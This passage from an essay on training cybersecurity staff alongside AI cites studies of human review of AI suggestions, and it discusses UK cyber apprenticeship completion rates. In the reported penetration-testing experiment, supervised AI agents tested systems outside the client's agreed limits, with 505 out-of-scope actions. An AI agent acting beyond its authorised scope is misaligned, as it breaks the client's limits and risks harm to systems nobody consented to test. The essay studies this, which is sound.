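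People under time pressure seem to review AI suggestions very little. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour contest with an AI assistant. Most had said they would want to understand its commands before running them, but participants rejected fewer than 1 per cent and typically sent back the result 23 seconds after receiving a suggestion. The best AI agent working alone would have come second. But one participant with no experience kept asking the assistant for explanations, used them in later attempts and solved several puzzles. Tang and colleagues did not test what participants could do afterwards without AI.

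A more realistic experiment found both benefits and dangers in supervising an agent. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 people in pairs by their experience of penetration testing and gave one of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to test the same network:

| | With an AI agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
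| People who found flaws in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the agreed limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The same agent working alone made 22 findings but never got into the internal network, so the human supervisors contributed something. However, most of them failed to keep the agent within the client's limits, which is one of the main reasons for having a supervisor. Four people accounted for most of the 505 actions outside those limits. Yu and colleagues measured performance during the test, so their results don't show whether supervising taught anyone to test. A stronger agent might also have needed less help to get inside.

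The evidence so far supports the critics' claim that beginners do not reliably check an agent's work, but it doesn't show that they can't learn to. Whether they learn probably depends a lot on feedback. A junior who searches for 20 planted errors and then sees the answers is doing something close to the replay exercise.

An employer with enough recruits could compare the two routes. Half the recruits would investigate alerts by hand for three months before auditing an agent, and the other half would audit from the first day, with planted errors and feedback. After six months, everyone would look for errors in the same set of AI verdicts and then investigate new alerts without AI. Those who audited from the first day might be just as good at catching the agent's errors but worse at investigating without AI. The employer would then have to decide how much being able to investigate without AI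 was worth.

### Apprenticeships

Apprenticeships combine paid work with training over a year or more, so they can teach local knowledge that a short exercise leaves out. But few people in England enter security this way. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that 590 people had started cyber apprenticeships there in 2023/24, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The minister had been asked whether apprenticeships would meet a shortage of qualified staff reported by 30 per cent of cyber firms.

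Many apprentices don't finish. Across all occupations, 65.4 per cent completed their apprenticeship in 2024/25, up from 60.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the UK government. If the 590 cyber apprentices finished at the same rate, about 386 would qualify. FE Week's *apprenticeship achievement rate falls just short of 67 target* reports that the share who stayed on their course also rose, from 61.9 to 66.7 per cent. Completion figures for security alone would be more useful, as would results from employers' own training programmes, though those results are hard to find.

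Completion rates are also a poor measure of what apprentices learned. Schemes could test apprentices without AI at the start and end of their training, using comparable sets of replayed alerts, and publish how many attacks they caught and how many false alarms they raised.
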